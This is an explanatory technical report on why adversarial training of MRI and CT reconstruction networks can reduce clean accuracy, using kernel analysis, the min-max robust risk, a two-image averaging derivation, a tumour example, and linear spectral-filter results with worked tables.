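# Why adversarial training can reduce the accuracy of image reconstruction

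## What does adversarial training ask of an image reconstruction network?

Image reconstruction means computing an image from indirect measurements. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records radio signals from the body, and a computed tomography (CT) scanner records how much X-rays weaken along many lines through it. Software turns these measurements into a picture, and neural networks have become very good at this. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition for MRI reconstruction, the top-performing methods were all networks trained end to end on example scans, according to *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (Heckel, Jacob and colleagues, 2024).

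Small changes in the measurements can cause such networks to reconstruct the image poorly. Adversarial training is a way to make them less sensitive to these changes. It trains the network to produce the correct image from measurements altered by the most harmful change of a limited size. This can make the network less accurate on unaltered measurements, partly because measurements sometimes contain little information about the image.

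### The forward operator and its kernel

The usual model of the measuring process is

y = Ax + z.

The vector x lists the pixel values of the image, y lists the measurements, and z is random noise. The matrix A is the forward operator, the known map from an image to its measurements before noise. In the simplest model of MRI, A takes the Fourier transform of the image and keeps only the coefficients that the scanner measures. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine ripples, with one coefficient for each pattern. The space of these coefficients is called k-space. Measuring all the coefficients takes long enough to burden patients and let movement blur the image, so many scans measure only some.

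An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknown values, and a scan that keeps 25% of the coefficients supplies 16,384 equations for them. The image changes h for which Ah = 0 therefore form a space of 49,152 dimensions, called the kernel (or null space) of A. Because A(x + h) = Ax, the images x and x + h give the same measurements, and no method can distinguish them using the data alone. In this example, the kernel consists of every image made only of unmeasured wave patterns. A small lesion contains patterns of many frequencies, so the scan captures some of it and the rest lies in the kernel. Most clinical scanners have several receiver coils, which add equations and can make the kernel smaller.

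A related difficulty arises when the forward operator A is ill-conditioned, meaning that it shrinks some image changes almost to zero without removing them. Suppose a blur reduces a fine texture to 1% of its strength. To restore the texture, a reconstruction method has to multiply that component of the data by 100, which also multiplies the noise in it by 100. Deblurring and CT have this problem, but the simple Fourier model above does not, because it either passes a wave pattern at full strength or drops it.

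### What a network trained on squared error returns

A reconstruction network f takes the measurements y and returns an estimate f(y) of the image. Many networks first compute a crude image, for instance by setting the missing MRI coefficients to zero and inverting the Fourier transform, and then clean it up with a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the image at several resolutions. Others, called unrolled networks, alternate between a learned clean-up step and a step that makes the image agree more closely with the measurements. Both kinds are trained on pairs of measurements and correct images, by adjusting the network's weights until its outputs are close to the correct images.

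The standard measure of closeness is the squared error ‖f(y) − x‖², the sum of the squared pixel differences. Imaging papers often convert its average per pixel, the mean squared error (MSE), into a peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE),

where M is the largest possible pixel value. The unit is the decibel (dB), higher is better, and a tenfold fall in the mean squared error adds 10 dB. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images window by window. If the windows have mean brightness m and n, variances s² and t², and covariance k, the score is

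SSIM = (2mn + c₁)(2k + c₂) / ((m² + n² + c₁)(s² + t² + c₂)),

with two small constants c₁ and c₂ that keep the division stable. The average over all windows equals 1 for identical images. The clean error of a network is its reconstruction error on test measurements to which nobody has added a perturbation. "Clean" measurements still contain the scanner's ordinary noise.

Squared error has a consequence that matters for everything that follows. Fix one measurement y. Several images may be compatible with it, some more probable than others, and the network has to commit to a single output a. Let m(y) be the conditional mean, the average of all compatible images weighted by their probability given y. Writing a − x as (a − m(y)) + (m(y) − x) and expanding the square gives

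E[‖a − x‖² | y] = ‖a − m(y)‖² + E[‖x − m(y)‖² | y].

The cross term disappears because m(y) − x averages to zero. The second term on the right does not depend on the output, so the best choice is a = m(y). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on squared error therefore leads to the conditional mean.

If 30% of patients have the image x₀ + h and the rest have x₀, where h is a detail in the kernel of the measurement operator, both groups produce the same measurements. Always omitting the detail gives an average squared error of 0.3‖h‖², and always including it gives 0.7‖h‖². The conditional mean, x₀ + 0.3h, gives only 0.21‖h‖², although it shows a faint version of the detail that no patient has. Ordinary training therefore already averages images that the measurements cannot distinguish. Adversarial training can extend this averaging to images whose measurements are merely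 close together.

### Why anyone wants more robustness

A real network is trained on a finite set of scans and only approximates the conditional mean. It can behave quite differently on inputs it wasn't trained on. Antun, Renna and colleagues made this a prominent concern in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019). They tested how six networks, four for MRI and two for CT, responded to tiny perturbations, small but visible additions such as letters and card symbols, and a change in the number of measurements.

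The results varied a good deal between networks. As the perturbation grew, Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, went from a very good reconstruction to an almost unrecognisable one, even though the perturbation stayed nearly invisible. The smallest perturbation was in a way more worrying, because it left an artefact that a clinician would find hard to dismiss as unphysical. Yet the same network reproduced added letters and symbols faithfully, while Ell 50, a CT network trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all the added details. Of the five networks that could accept more measurements than they had trained on, three got worse with the extra data, one stagnated and only Deep MRI improved. Adversarial training addresses the tiny perturbations but offers no obvious help when the number of measurements changes.

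Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, traced the sensitivity to the forward operator. If a network reconstructs two clearly different images well, and the difference between them lies in or near the operator's kernel, then a very small change in the measurements must produce a large change in the output. A network that recovers more detail than the measurements support is therefore sensitive to small changes in them, whatever its architecture.

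Antun and colleagues also reported that the same perturbations hardly affected classical methods, which look for an image that fits the data and has a simple structure. That comparison favours the classical methods, because the perturbations were designed to harm the networks. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) cites later experiments in which classical methods were similarly sensitive. It remains unclear whether networks are more fragile than classical methods, but there is much less doubt that they are fragile.

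*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. In it, Buğday, Saeys and Peck tested two pretrained networks, a U-Net and the unrolled E2E-VarNet, on the knee and brain scans of the public fastMRI dataset. They looked for changes to the k-space data, too small to notice, that would make a network draw a short white line absent from the original reconstruction. They then compared the disturbed and undisturbed versions before reconstruction (using the plain inverse Fourier transform) and after it. The table gives the averages.

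| Network and data | PSNR before reconstruction (dB) | PSNR after reconstruction (dB) | SSIM after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.60 | 34.24 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.35 | 28.48 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.72 | 26.00 | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.69 | 31.70 | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.10 | 41.72 | 0.98 |

Practically identical inputs produced different outputs. In many cases the damage spread well past the inserted line, and in knee scans it changed the apparent shape of the joint. These figures compare one reconstruction with another rather than with the true image, so they measure how much the output changed, not how accurate it was originally.

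Buğday and colleagues also checked whether a user could spot the false details by comparing the network's image with a classical reconstruction of the same data. PSNR, SSIM and normalised root mean squared error all failed to reveal them, because their distributions for disturbed and undisturbed scans overlapped almost completely. Scores averaged over a whole image are a poor guide to one small false structure, which limits PSNR and SSIM as measures of accuracy.

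The study goes further and concludes that such hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. Its experiments do not establish this, because they used perturbations found by search rather than random noise. Gottschling and colleagues drew 100 random perturbations, picked the one with the worst result by eye, and found a false dark area in Deep MRI's output. Random noise can therefore cause a hallucination, but this experiment gives no usable estimate of how often it does. Buğday and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a possible remedy but do not test it.

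### Perturbing the image or the measurements

Antun and colleagues placed most of their perturbations in the image and passed the altered image through the forward operator. Buğday and colleagues altered the measurements directly. The difference can be large, and Raj, Bresler and Li (2020), in *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, show why with an example of two pixels. Let

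A = diag(1, r), with r much smaller than 1,

so that A keeps the first pixel and shrinks the second by the factor r. The exact inverse, f = diag(1, 1/r), reconstructs every noise-free measurement perfectly.

If the second pixel of the image changes by ε, the forward operator shrinks the change to rε and the inverse enlarges it back to ε. The output then differs from the original image by ε. If the second measurement changes by ε instead, the inverse enlarges the change to ε/r. With ε = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the errors are 0.1 and 10, so a robustness test that perturbs only the image would miss the larger error.

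What counts as an error also depends on whether the image or the measurements change. When the image itself changes, the network should return the changed image, so the "error" of ε is faithful reproduction. It should still return the original x when something disturbs the measurements.

Raj and colleagues give two further reasons for perturbing the measurements rather than the image. First, some disturbances do not correspond to any image, because the forward operator cannot produce them. Second, if the true forward operator differs slightly from the one assumed in training, the mismatch also disturbs the measurements. How much the choice matters depends on A. In the simple Fourier model, with the usual scaling, every measurement perturbation corresponds to an image perturbation of equal size, so both kinds of test cover the same disturbances. In an ill-conditioned problem, a small measurement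 perturbation may correspond to a large change in the image. The definitions below all apply the perturbation to the measurements.

### The min-max objective

Standard training looks for the network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E ‖f(y) − x‖²,

where E is the average over images and their noisy measurements, in practice over the training set. Adversarial training replaces this with

minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + e) − x‖² ].

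The vector e is the perturbation, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest Euclidean length that e may have. For MRI, Krainovic and colleagues considered budgets of up to 3% of the average energy of the measurements, which corresponds to a perturbation about 17% as long as a typical measurement vector.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this formulation at the centre of adversarial training for image classifiers, and noted that the idea goes back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics. The formulation nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation within the budget that makes the reconstruction of a single measurement worst, with the network held fixed. The outer minimisation then changes the weights to reduce the error under those perturbations. The worst perturbations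 change as the network changes, so the inner search has to be repeated.

The maximum is inside the average, so each measurement receives its own worst-case perturbation. Raj and colleagues also consider a version that requires less computation, in which all measurements share one perturbation, but point out that this perturbation need not be the worst for any of them. The target x stays the same however the perturbation alters the measurements, so the network has to return the same image from every point within distance ε of y.

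The quantity that adversarial training minimises is the robust risk,

R(f, ε) = E [ max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of ‖f(y + e) − x‖² ].

At ε = 0 the robust risk reduces to the ordinary expected squared error, the clean error R(f, 0). For any network f, the robust risk is at least as large as the clean error, because e = 0 is always a permitted perturbation.

The conditional mean has the lowest clean error of any function of y. The function that minimises the robust risk can therefore match it at best, and has a higher clean error wherever the two differ. This result applies to ideal solutions. A standard network trained on limited data is not exactly the conditional mean, so in an experiment the adversarially trained network could in principle have the lower clean error.

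Some versions of adversarial training include the clean error in the loss. Raj and colleagues minimise the clean error plus λ times the error under perturbation. In the first rounds of training they use only the clean error, because a perturbation chosen to harm a still random network is close to random and can make training diverge.

### Projected gradient descent and its cost

For a deep network there is no formula for the worst perturbation. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this setting climbs, since it seeks a maximum. Krainovic and colleagues start from e = 0 and repeat the following update N times:

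e ← P( e + 2.5 · (ε/N) · g/‖g‖ ).

The vector g is the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the perturbation e. It points in the direction in which a small change to e raises the error fastest. Each update takes a step of fixed length in that direction. If e is then longer than ε, the projection P scales it back to length ε. The factor 2.5 makes the steps long enough to reach the edge of the ball of permitted perturbations and move along it. After the last step, the training procedure uses y + e as an ordinary input with target x and updates the weights.

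PGD may stop at a local maximum and miss a perturbation that causes a larger loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were close together. This is reassuring, but they tested classifiers, with a limit on the change to each pixel. For reconstruction networks, it is safest to treat the robust risk computed with PGD as a lower bound on the true one.

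The search also takes a lot of computation. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network to obtain the gradient, and all the steps must finish before the weights are updated once. On a denoising task with three PGD steps, Krainovic and colleagues found that adversarial training took 9.7 hours of GPU time to converge, compared with 3.0 hours for standard training. Both methods used about the same memory and needed roughly 600 passes through the data, so nearly all of the extra time came from the search.

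A more thorough search takes longer. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that one pass through its training data takes 13.4 seconds with three search steps, and its figures imply about 110 seconds with forty. The steps cannot run in parallel because each starts from the perturbation that the previous one produced. Raj and colleagues judged that PGD required too much computation for training on large datasets, and replaced it with a second network, a perturbation generator, that computes a perturbation directly from the measurements.

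## Why does the worst-case objective make a network average different images?

Two different images can have measurements so close together that some measurement lies within distance ε of both. At that measurement, adversarial training gives the network two targets, but the network can return only one image. The derivation below, which is original to this report, gives the best possible output when only two images exist.

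Let the image be x₁ with probability p and x₂ with probability 1 − p. The images lie a distance D = ‖x₁ − x₂‖ apart. Their noise-free measurements y₁ = Ax₁ and y₂ = Ax₂ lie a distance d = ‖y₁ − y₂‖ apart, which can be far smaller than D if the forward operator A shrinks the difference between the images. The perturbation set B₁ is the ball of radius ε around y₁. It contains every measurement that a permitted perturbation can turn y₁ into, and B₂ is the same for y₂. The robust risk is then

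R = p · max over u in B₁ of ‖f(u) − x₁‖² + (1 − p) · max over u in B₂ of ‖f(u) − x₂‖².

For now, f may be any function at all.

### How the result depends on the distance between the measurements

If d is greater than 2ε, the two perturbation sets do not touch. The network can return x₁ everywhere in B₁ and x₂ everywhere in B₂, which makes the robust risk zero. The clean error is then also zero, so robustness does not reduce accuracy.

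If d is at most 2ε, the sets overlap. Take any shared measurement u and write a for the network's output there. The largest error over B₁ is at least the error at u, and the same goes for B₂, so

R ≥ p‖a − x₁‖² + (1 − p)‖a − x₂‖².

The right-hand side is smallest at the weighted average a = p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂, for the same reason that squared error leads to the conditional mean. This average lies (1 − p)D from x₁ and pD from x₂. Putting these distances in gives

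R ≥ p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D².

A network that returns the average everywhere reaches this bound, so the bound is the lowest possible robust risk. Any network that reaches it must return the average at every shared measurement. The bound does not depend on d, so the lowest robust risk jumps from zero to p(1 − p)D² as soon as the sets touch.

The effect on the clean error depends on whether y₁ and y₂ are themselves shared measurements. They are if d is at most ε, because each then lies in the other's perturbation set.

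Suppose d is greater than ε but no greater than 2ε. The network must return the average at measurements between y₁ and y₂, but not at y₁ and y₂ themselves. At y₁ its output only has to lie within (1 − p)D of x₁, because the largest error over B₁ is already that big, so returning x₁ exactly does not lower the robust risk. A network that recovers both images exactly from their clean measurements therefore has the same robust risk as one that returns the average everywhere and has a clean error of p(1 − p)D². Adding the clean error to the loss, as Raj and colleagues do, gives the network with exact recovery the lower loss.

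If d is at most ε, the average is also the only optimal output at y₁ and y₂, and the clean error is p(1 − p)D². Adding a clean-error term to the objective may not reduce this error. When p = 1/2, the average remains the best output if the error under perturbation has at least as much weight as the clean error. If it has half the weight of the clean error, the best network's clean reconstructions are each D/3 from the correct image instead of D/2.

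Standard training on the same noise-free data can recover both images exactly whenever d is greater than zero, whereas adversarial training averages them whenever d is at most ε. (With random noise, standard training also averages images that can produce the same measurement, but the weights then depend on how probable each noise value is.)

### Half a tumour

Gottschling and colleagues built an example that closely fits this description. Their "images" are one-dimensional signals of 512 samples, and the forward operator keeps 77 Fourier coefficients, mostly low frequencies. A narrow feature made up largely of high frequencies represents a tumour. Its norm is 0.4, but the norm of its measurements is only 0.005566, about 1.4% as large. The training set consisted of 75 signals without the tumour and copies of six of them with the tumour added. A U-Net trained in the ordinary way approximately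 recovered both versions, while a classical method missed the tumour altogether. Small perturbations then made the U-Net add a tumour to a healthy signal or remove one that was there.

This network was not trained adversarially, but the two-image result shows what an ideal robust network would do. Each of the six pairs contains one signal with the tumour and one without, so p = 1/2 for any such pair taken alone. Once ε reaches 0.005566, the ideal robust network returns the healthy signal plus half a tumour for both. Each reconstruction is 0.2 from the correct signal, so the clean error, which is the squared distance, is 0.04. A network that recovered both signals exactly would have a robust risk of 0.16, four times the lowest possible value.

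So the ideal network no longer switches between no tumour and a complete one, but it gives the healthy patient a faint tumour even when nobody disturbs the measurements. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. A reconstruction method whose output changes too little under noise must insert some false details that are small relative to the differences between images that could have produced the same noisy measurement.

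The outcome is worse for a rare tumour. If only 1% of patients have it, the ideal network puts a tumour at 1% of its true strength in every image. Healthy patients' images are almost perfect, with an error of 0.004, but the error for patients with the tumour is 0.396, nearly the whole tumour. Yet the clean error over all patients is only about 0.0016, compared with 0.04 when half of them have the tumour, so the average loss can be small even when a rare detail is almost completely removed.

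Adversarial training changes the objective. In the example, if ε is at least d, a network that minimises the robust risk cannot also fit the two signals closely. Gottschling and colleagues overlook this change. They treat adversarial training as a way of enlarging the training set and expect it not to cure instability, because they argue that a flexible enough network will still fit all the training pairs closely and so remain unstable.

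Their argument holds when ε is small. With ε = 0.002, the ideal network can return the correct signal under every permitted perturbation. But a perturbation of length 0.003566 moves the healthy measurement into the other signal's perturbation set, where the network returns a complete tumour.

### Clusters and chains of images

The two-image result extends directly to any number of images, provided that some measurement u belongs to all their perturbation sets. If image xᵢ has probability pᵢ and the probabilities add up to 1, then

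R ≥ Σ pᵢ‖f(u) − xᵢ‖².

The best output at u is the weighted average of all the images. The lowest robust risk is their weighted variance, the average squared distance from that average. If all the clean measurements also lie within ε of one another, each belongs to every perturbation set, so the ideal network returns the same average for all of them.

The error grows with the number of images. For n equally probable images, each a distance D from all the others, the variance is (n − 1)D²/(2n). This is D²/4 for two images and D²/3 for three, and it approaches D²/2 as n grows.

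Iagaru and colleagues use the term feasible set for all the images that could have produced a given noisy measurement u. If the noise can have any length up to ε, the feasible set of u contains the images whose targets conflict at u. Its size depends on both the forward operator and which images occur. For example, a detail that barely changes the scanner's measurement causes no conflict if no patient has it.

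A chain of images is harder to analyse, because neighbouring perturbation sets overlap without all of them sharing a point. Take three equally probable images, x₁, x₂ and x₃, whose measurements lie in that order on a line, 1.5ε apart. The outer two measurements are 3ε apart, so their perturbation sets don't overlap, but both overlap with the middle set. Suppose x₂ is at distance D from both x₁ and x₃, and let rᵢ be the network's largest error over the perturbation set of xᵢ. For any measurement in both the x₁ and x₂ sets, the network's single output must lie within r₁ of x₁ and within r₂ of x₂, so r₁ + r₂ ≥ D. Likewise, r₂ + r₃ ≥ D.

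Minimising (r₁² + r₂² + r₃²)/3 under these two conditions gives r₁ = r₃ = D/3 and r₂ = 2D/3. The best output in the overlap of x₁ and x₂ is therefore two thirds x₁ and one third x₂, although the images are equally probable. The weights are unequal because the objective includes only the largest error for each image. Once the network makes an error of 2D/3 for x₂ on one side of the chain, an equal error on the other side does not increase the objective, so the weights in the average depend on the rest of the chain as well as on the probabilities.

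Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, worked out the corresponding problem for classifiers. Given three equally probable examples from different classes, the best classifier is right half the time if every two of their perturbation sets overlap but no point is in all three, and a third of the time if all three share a point. For a whole dataset, their method lists every group of examples from different classes whose perturbation sets share a point, then finds the best classifier by linear programming. They found that the full problem could become too large to solve in practice. In reconstruction, every distinct image acts as its own class, so the list of groups would be even longer.

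A network does not have to output the same average image for every measurement in a long chain. For example, if the image brightens at a constant rate along a long row of closely spaced measurements, the images that conflict at a measurement away from the ends lie evenly on both sides of the correct one. The best compromise is then the correct image, and the clean error there can be zero. Averaging reduces clean accuracy when the conflicting images lie unevenly around the correct one, as the two signals with and without the tumour do.

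The robust risk is still positive in this example because a perturbed measurement does not determine which of the neighbouring images it came from. *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024) shows that, when error is measured as the largest error at any input, the lowest possible loss is proportional to the greatest variation of the true function within a perturbation set. By that measure, the best shared output for two images is their midpoint, whatever their probabilities, and its error is D/2.

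Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues (2026), in *Average Kernel Sizes*, prove a related bound for almost any forward operator and kind of noise. They average the distance between images that can give the same noisy measurement, and show that no reconstruction method can have an error below half that average. A limit like the D/2 in the two-image example therefore also applies beyond that simple model. But the bound is on error for noisy measurements, so it does not imply that an adversarially trained network must do badly on clean ones.

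### Why the conflict is less common in classification

Adversarial training need not involve conflicting targets in classification. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved that if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays correct under every perturbation smaller than r. They then measured the separation in four image datasets, taking distance as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart. The smallest separation in any of the four datasets was 0.094, after they set aside three faulty examples. Both distances exceed 2ε, since the usual perturbation budget ε is 0.031 in each case. Adversarial training still reduces accuracy on such data, which Yang and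 colleagues attribute to the training methods.

Image reconstruction is less favourable than classification in two ways. Two photographs of different dogs can be close together without reducing a classifier's accuracy, because both have the label "dog", but a reconstruction network has to return each picture correctly. The relevant distance is also the one between the measurements, after the forward operator has been applied. The tumour signals were 0.4 apart, but their measurements were less than 0.006 apart.

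Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, state that standard and adversarial training with squared error have the same solution, given unlimited data, if the correct output is constant across each perturbation set. Reconstruction violates this condition wherever neighbouring measurements belong to different images.

In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trace the loss of accuracy in classifiers to a training target that stays fixed even where the correct answer changes. They demonstrated the effect with a small network that assigned one of two classes to a single number. Even with 60,000 training examples, far more than such a simple task needs, adversarial training produced a smoothed version of the true class probabilities. They also note that a formula for the optimum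 is hard to derive even for simple distributions like this one. The same difficulty arises with chains of images.

### What smoothness and limited capacity change

The results above assume that the network can represent any function and that training finds the exact minimum. A real network's output cannot change arbitrarily fast as its input changes, so the network can also average images for clean measurements where the objective does not require it.

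The local Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest ratio of output change to input change near a given measurement. Suppose that d lies between ε and 2ε. The shared measurement nearest to y₁ is then at distance d − ε from it, and the network has to return the average there. Its output at y₁ can differ from the average by at most L(d − ε), so it can recover x₁ exactly only if

L ≥ (1 − p)D/(d − ε).

The required L grows without limit as ε approaches d. The table gives the values for the tumour signals with p = 1/2. The clean error is that of a network with the lowest possible robust risk, and the last column gives the smallest L that lets such a network recover both clean signals exactly.

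| Budget ε | Lowest robust risk | Clean error | L needed for exact clean recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| 0.004 | 0.04 | 0 to 0.04 | 128 |
| 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Impossible |

At ε = 0.002, the output has to switch from one signal to the other across a gap of 0.001566 between the perturbation sets. At ε = 0.004, the output only has to change by half a tumour over the same distance, so L can be smaller. Both values of L are well above the 72 required for standard training.

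If the architecture or a penalty on large weights keeps L at 72, a network trained with ε = 0.004 that reaches the lowest robust risk must have an error of at least 0.2 − 72 × 0.001566, or about 0.087, on each clean signal. Standard training could recover both signals exactly under the same limit. The error arises because the network has to return the average of the two signals at nearby inputs and cannot change its output fast enough to reach the correct signal at the clean input. The objective itself does not require this error.

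Limited capacity can have a similar effect. A function that returns the average in a narrow region and the exact images on either side is more complicated than one that returns the average everywhere. A small network may be able to represent only the simpler function. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) examines the tension between robustness and simplicity in classifiers. Experiments would have to show how much limited capacity matters for reconstruction networks. It is not always the reason accuracy falls. In Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network classified all the training images correctly, with and without perturbations, but its accuracy on clean test images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after standard training.

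Inexact optimisation can reduce this averaging. The average is optimal only because the inner maximisation finds the shared measurements. If projected gradient descent stops before it reaches them, training does not push the network towards the average, and the network may be more accurate on clean measurements but less robust than the ideal one.

A finite training set may also contain no two scans with measurements within 2ε of each other. A flexible network can then reach zero robust risk on the training set without averaging, and any loss of accuracy shows up only on new scans. Raghunathan and colleagues constructed a regression problem in which this happens. The correct function is a staircase, flat around each whole number, and the perturbation sets do not overlap. Most inputs are whole numbers, so a straight line fits them well. An adversarially trained model must also fit the flat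 steps, which requires a more complicated function, and with few examples it had a higher test error than a model trained normally. With enough examples, the gap closed and then reversed. But more data cannot remove the averaging when d is at most ε, because both images remain possible at the same measurement.

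## How large is the loss when it can be calculated exactly?

The loss has an exact formula in some cases where the network is linear, meaning that it multiplies the measurements y by a fixed matrix B, so f(y) = By. A linear network is much less capable than a U-Net, but it is simple enough that researchers can find the best robust reconstruction and compare its clean error with that of standard training. Raj and colleagues did this for a general forward operator without noise, and Krainovic and colleagues did it for denoising, where the measurement is the image plus noise.

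### Splitting the image into components

Every forward operator A has a singular value decomposition,

A = U · diag(r₁, r₂, …) · Vᵀ.

The columns of V are perpendicular patterns that together can make up any image, and the columns of U do the same for measurements. The operator turns the i-th image pattern into the i-th measurement pattern, scaled by the singular value rᵢ. Image patterns with rᵢ = 0 lie in the kernel, and an ill-conditioned operator also has patterns whose rᵢ is very small but not zero.

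A reconstruction can multiply the i-th measurement pattern by its own gain qᵢ, so that the pattern reappears in the image at qᵢrᵢ times its original strength. The pseudo-inverse, which is the exact inverse apart from the kernel, uses qᵢ = 1/rᵢ. This restores every measured pattern fully, but it also multiplies any disturbance in the i-th measurement pattern by 1/rᵢ.

Spectral filters are methods that limit this by using smaller gains. *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (Burger, Kabri and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. The classical example is Tikhonov regularisation, which uses the gain r/(r² + t) for a chosen t > 0. This gain is close to 1/r for strongly measured patterns and close to zero for very weakly measured ones.

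### The best filter against a shared perturbation

Raj and colleagues' Theorem 1 solves the problem

minimise over B: max over ‖e‖ ≤ ε of E[ ‖BAx − x‖² + λ‖B(Ax + e) − x‖² ].

This version of adversarial training takes less computation and uses one perturbation e for all images, so its solution can differ from that of the per-image problem.

The theorem assumes that the measurements contain no noise, that the images average to zero, and that their components are uncorrelated with variance 1. Number the nonzero singular values from smallest to largest. The best B then uses the same patterns as the pseudo-inverse, with gains

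qᵢ = q for the m weakest components, and qᵢ = 1/rᵢ for the others,

where

q = (r₁ + … + r_m) / (r₁² + … + r_m² + h), with h = λε²/(1 + λ).

The number q is a cap on the filter's gain. The filter inverts a component exactly if that requires a gain below q, and otherwise uses a gain of q. The cap affects m components, so m depends on ε, λ and the singular values.

The proof starts by expanding the error under perturbation:

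E‖B(Ax + e) − x‖² = E‖BAx − x‖² + 2(Be)ᵀE[BAx − x] + ‖Be‖².

The middle term is zero because the images average to zero. Only ‖Be‖² still depends on the perturbation. It is largest when e points in the direction B amplifies most, where it equals ε² times the square of B's largest gain.

The next step is to show that B should not mix components. Mixing adds to the clean error, and removing it cannot increase the largest gain. (Raj and colleagues reach the same conclusion with Lagrange multipliers.) The problem is now to choose gains that minimise

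(1 + λ) Σ(1 − qᵢrᵢ)² + λε² · (largest qᵢ)².

The penalty depends only on the largest gain. If that gain is q, every other gain can rise to q without increasing the penalty, so the best gain for each component is the smaller of 1/rᵢ and q. The remaining expression is quadratic in q, and minimizing it gives the formula above.

When the cap affects only one component, that component's gain is r₁/(r₁² + h), which is Tikhonov's formula with t = h. Unlike Tikhonov regularisation, which lowers every gain, this filter lowers only the largest ones. Burger and colleagues also report a proof that adversarial training of spectral filters is a convergent regularisation method. Roughly, this means the reconstruction approaches the pseudo-inverse as the noise vanishes.

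### Two pixels, one of them weakly measured

For the two-pixel operator A = diag(1, r) from earlier, with equal weights on the clean and perturbed errors (λ = 1), Raj and colleagues' filter is

B = diag(1, r/(r² + 0.5ε²)).

If r = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the exact inverse has a gain of 10 on the second pixel, and the robust filter has a gain of 0.1/(0.01 + 0.02) = 3.33. With the robust filter, the worst perturbation changes the output by 0.67 instead of 2. But on clean data, the filter loses two thirds of the second pixel's true value, because it returns only 3.33 × 0.1 = 0.33 of it.

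The average clean error rises from zero to 0.44, compared with an average image energy (squared length) of 2. Under the shared perturbation, the average error falls from 4 to 0.89. The table shows how the result changes with the budget when r = 0.1.

| Budget ε | Gain on second pixel | Share of second pixel lost on clean data | Output change, exact inverse | Output change, robust filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
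| 0.05 | 8.89 | 11% | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 6.67 | 33% | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 67% | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 89% | 4 | 0.44 |

In this range, the perturbation can change the robust filter's output by at most about 0.71, because the filter discards more and more of the second pixel.

The loss depends on the ratio of ε to r. The pixel loses half its value when ε is 1.41 times r. With r = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the loss is 2.4%, so a well-conditioned operator allows robustness with little loss of accuracy.

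The formula for B requires the second pixel to have the larger gain, so it holds only while r/(r² + 0.5ε²) is at least 1. For r = 0.1, this is true up to a budget of about 0.42. At ε = 0.5, the formula would give the second pixel a gain of 0.74, less than the first pixel's gain of 1. The cap then applies to both pixels, and the theorem with m = 2 gives both a gain of 1.1/(1.01 + 0.125) = 0.97. The filter now loses 3% of the first pixel too, although the operator measures it perfectly.

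Raj and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically. They trained a one-layer linear network on 50,000 random signals of 20 values, each with 10 measurements, and set two of the operator's singular values to 0.001 and 0.0001. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 1, the trained matrix differed from the predicted one by 2.4%, measured by the square root of the summed squares of the entries.

In this experiment, the exact inverse would have turned a perturbation of length 0.1 into an error of 1,000. The robust filter discards nearly all of the two weak components, which raises the clean error from 10 to about 12, out of a total signal energy of 20. The original error of 10 comes from the kernel, and no linear method can avoid it on these signals.

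### What changes when each image has its own perturbation

A perturbation chosen for a single image can point in the same direction as the error that the filter already makes on that image. The middle term in the expansion above then no longer averages to zero. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, measured its effect for linear estimators. They studied Kalman filters, which estimate the state of a moving system from noisy sensor readings, but their result covers linear inverse problems in general. For any matrix B and normally distributed images and noise, the robust risk exceeds the clean error by at least

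2ε · E‖Bᵀ(x − By)‖ + ε² · (smallest gain)²,

and by at most the same expression with the largest gain in place of the smallest. The first term is missing from the shared-perturbation problem. It is proportional to ε rather than ε², so for small budgets it can be the larger part of the harm.

Suppose the pixel values in the two-pixel example are normally distributed. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the robust filter's average error is 0.89 under the shared perturbation but 1.60 when each image receives its own perturbation. The exact inverse has zero clean error, so its average error is 4 in both cases.

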